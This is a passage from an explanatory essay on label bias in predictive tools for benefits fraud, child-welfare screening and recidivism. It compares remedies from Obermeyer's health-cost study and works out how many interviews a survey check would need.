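| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 20 | 20 |
| Claims with honest mistakes | 80 | 30 |
| Claims with label 1 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |

A model trained on this label will rate group A as twice as risky. Returns to prison for parole violations have a similar flaw, because they can result from either missed meetings or new crimes.

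A benefits agency can do more about the problem than a court can. It already has the incorrect claims, so it can ask experienced staff to review a sample and judge which errors were deliberate. They will get some wrong, but they can usually tell a mistyped date from a child who doesn't exist. The agency can also check a random sample of all claims, so the labels don't depend on its earlier suspicions. A court can't investigate a random sample of people for undetected burglaries.

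### Child-welfare screening

Child-welfare agencies use screening tools to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The agencies want to predict harm to a child, but the tools' builders may have to use a label based on later involvement with the agency, such as another report or the child's removal from home. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* raises the concern that these tools may simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

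Suppose two families treat their children equally badly, but one relies on public clinics and housing support while the other pays for private help. The first family meets more officials who might report it, so it is more likely to get label 1. A model that uses past contact with public services as a predictor will learn this difference in reporting as a difference in risk.

The agency's own decisions can also produce the label. If a high score leads to an investigation, the investigator may find problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the agency may then open a new case. A low-scoring family with the same problems gets no visit and keeps a label of 0. Close supervision on probation affects recidivism labels in the same way.

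Researchers could compare the scores with hospital records of children's injuries, which provide evidence about the same child from a different institution. The records would miss most neglect and any untreated injury, but this is still a better check than most court datasets allow.

### Which remedies carry over

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias with better labels, without new statistical techniques. In their case, the hospital's files already contained a better label. Recidivism researchers don't have an equivalent, so they can adopt only some of the remedies.

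Accurate naming is the easiest remedy to adopt because it requires no new data. Obermeyer told senators that developers whose algorithms predict costs should not be able to claim to predict health needs, and that public programmes such as Medicare should set clear criteria for the AI products they pay for. Courts and prison services could likewise refuse to buy a tool described as predicting "reoffending" if its developer trained it on arrests. "Risk of a new arrest within two years" is a correct description, though a less impressive one.

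A narrower label can also help. Training on avoidable costs raised the Black share of the highest-risk group without using a direct measure of health. A rough equivalent for courts would be to predict only serious violent offences, whose discovery depends less on where police patrol. However, the data would then contain fewer positive cases.

Testing a tool on independent data, which Obermeyer also recommends, is less useful for recidivism. Such a test can show that a model trained in one county predicts arrests badly in another. But if both counties police drug offences unevenly, the second county's records will contain the same errors as the first's.

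Combining labels would also work less well for recidivism than it did for health costs. Adding predicted health to predicted cost worked because the health data contained new information. Averaging arrests and convictions would add much less, since a person whom police never arrest will almost never have a conviction.

The closest substitute for the hospital's blood tests would be confidential interviews with a random sample of people in the dataset. Researchers could ask about new offences and compare the answers with the labels. To estimate the share of reoffenders whose reoffending appears in the records, to within about five percentage points, they would need roughly 385 reoffenders in each group. If 40% of people reoffend, they would need about 960 interviews per group, which is expensive but feasible. The estimates would be misleading if one group answered less honestly than another,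 and the interviews would not correct the labels of people outside the sample.
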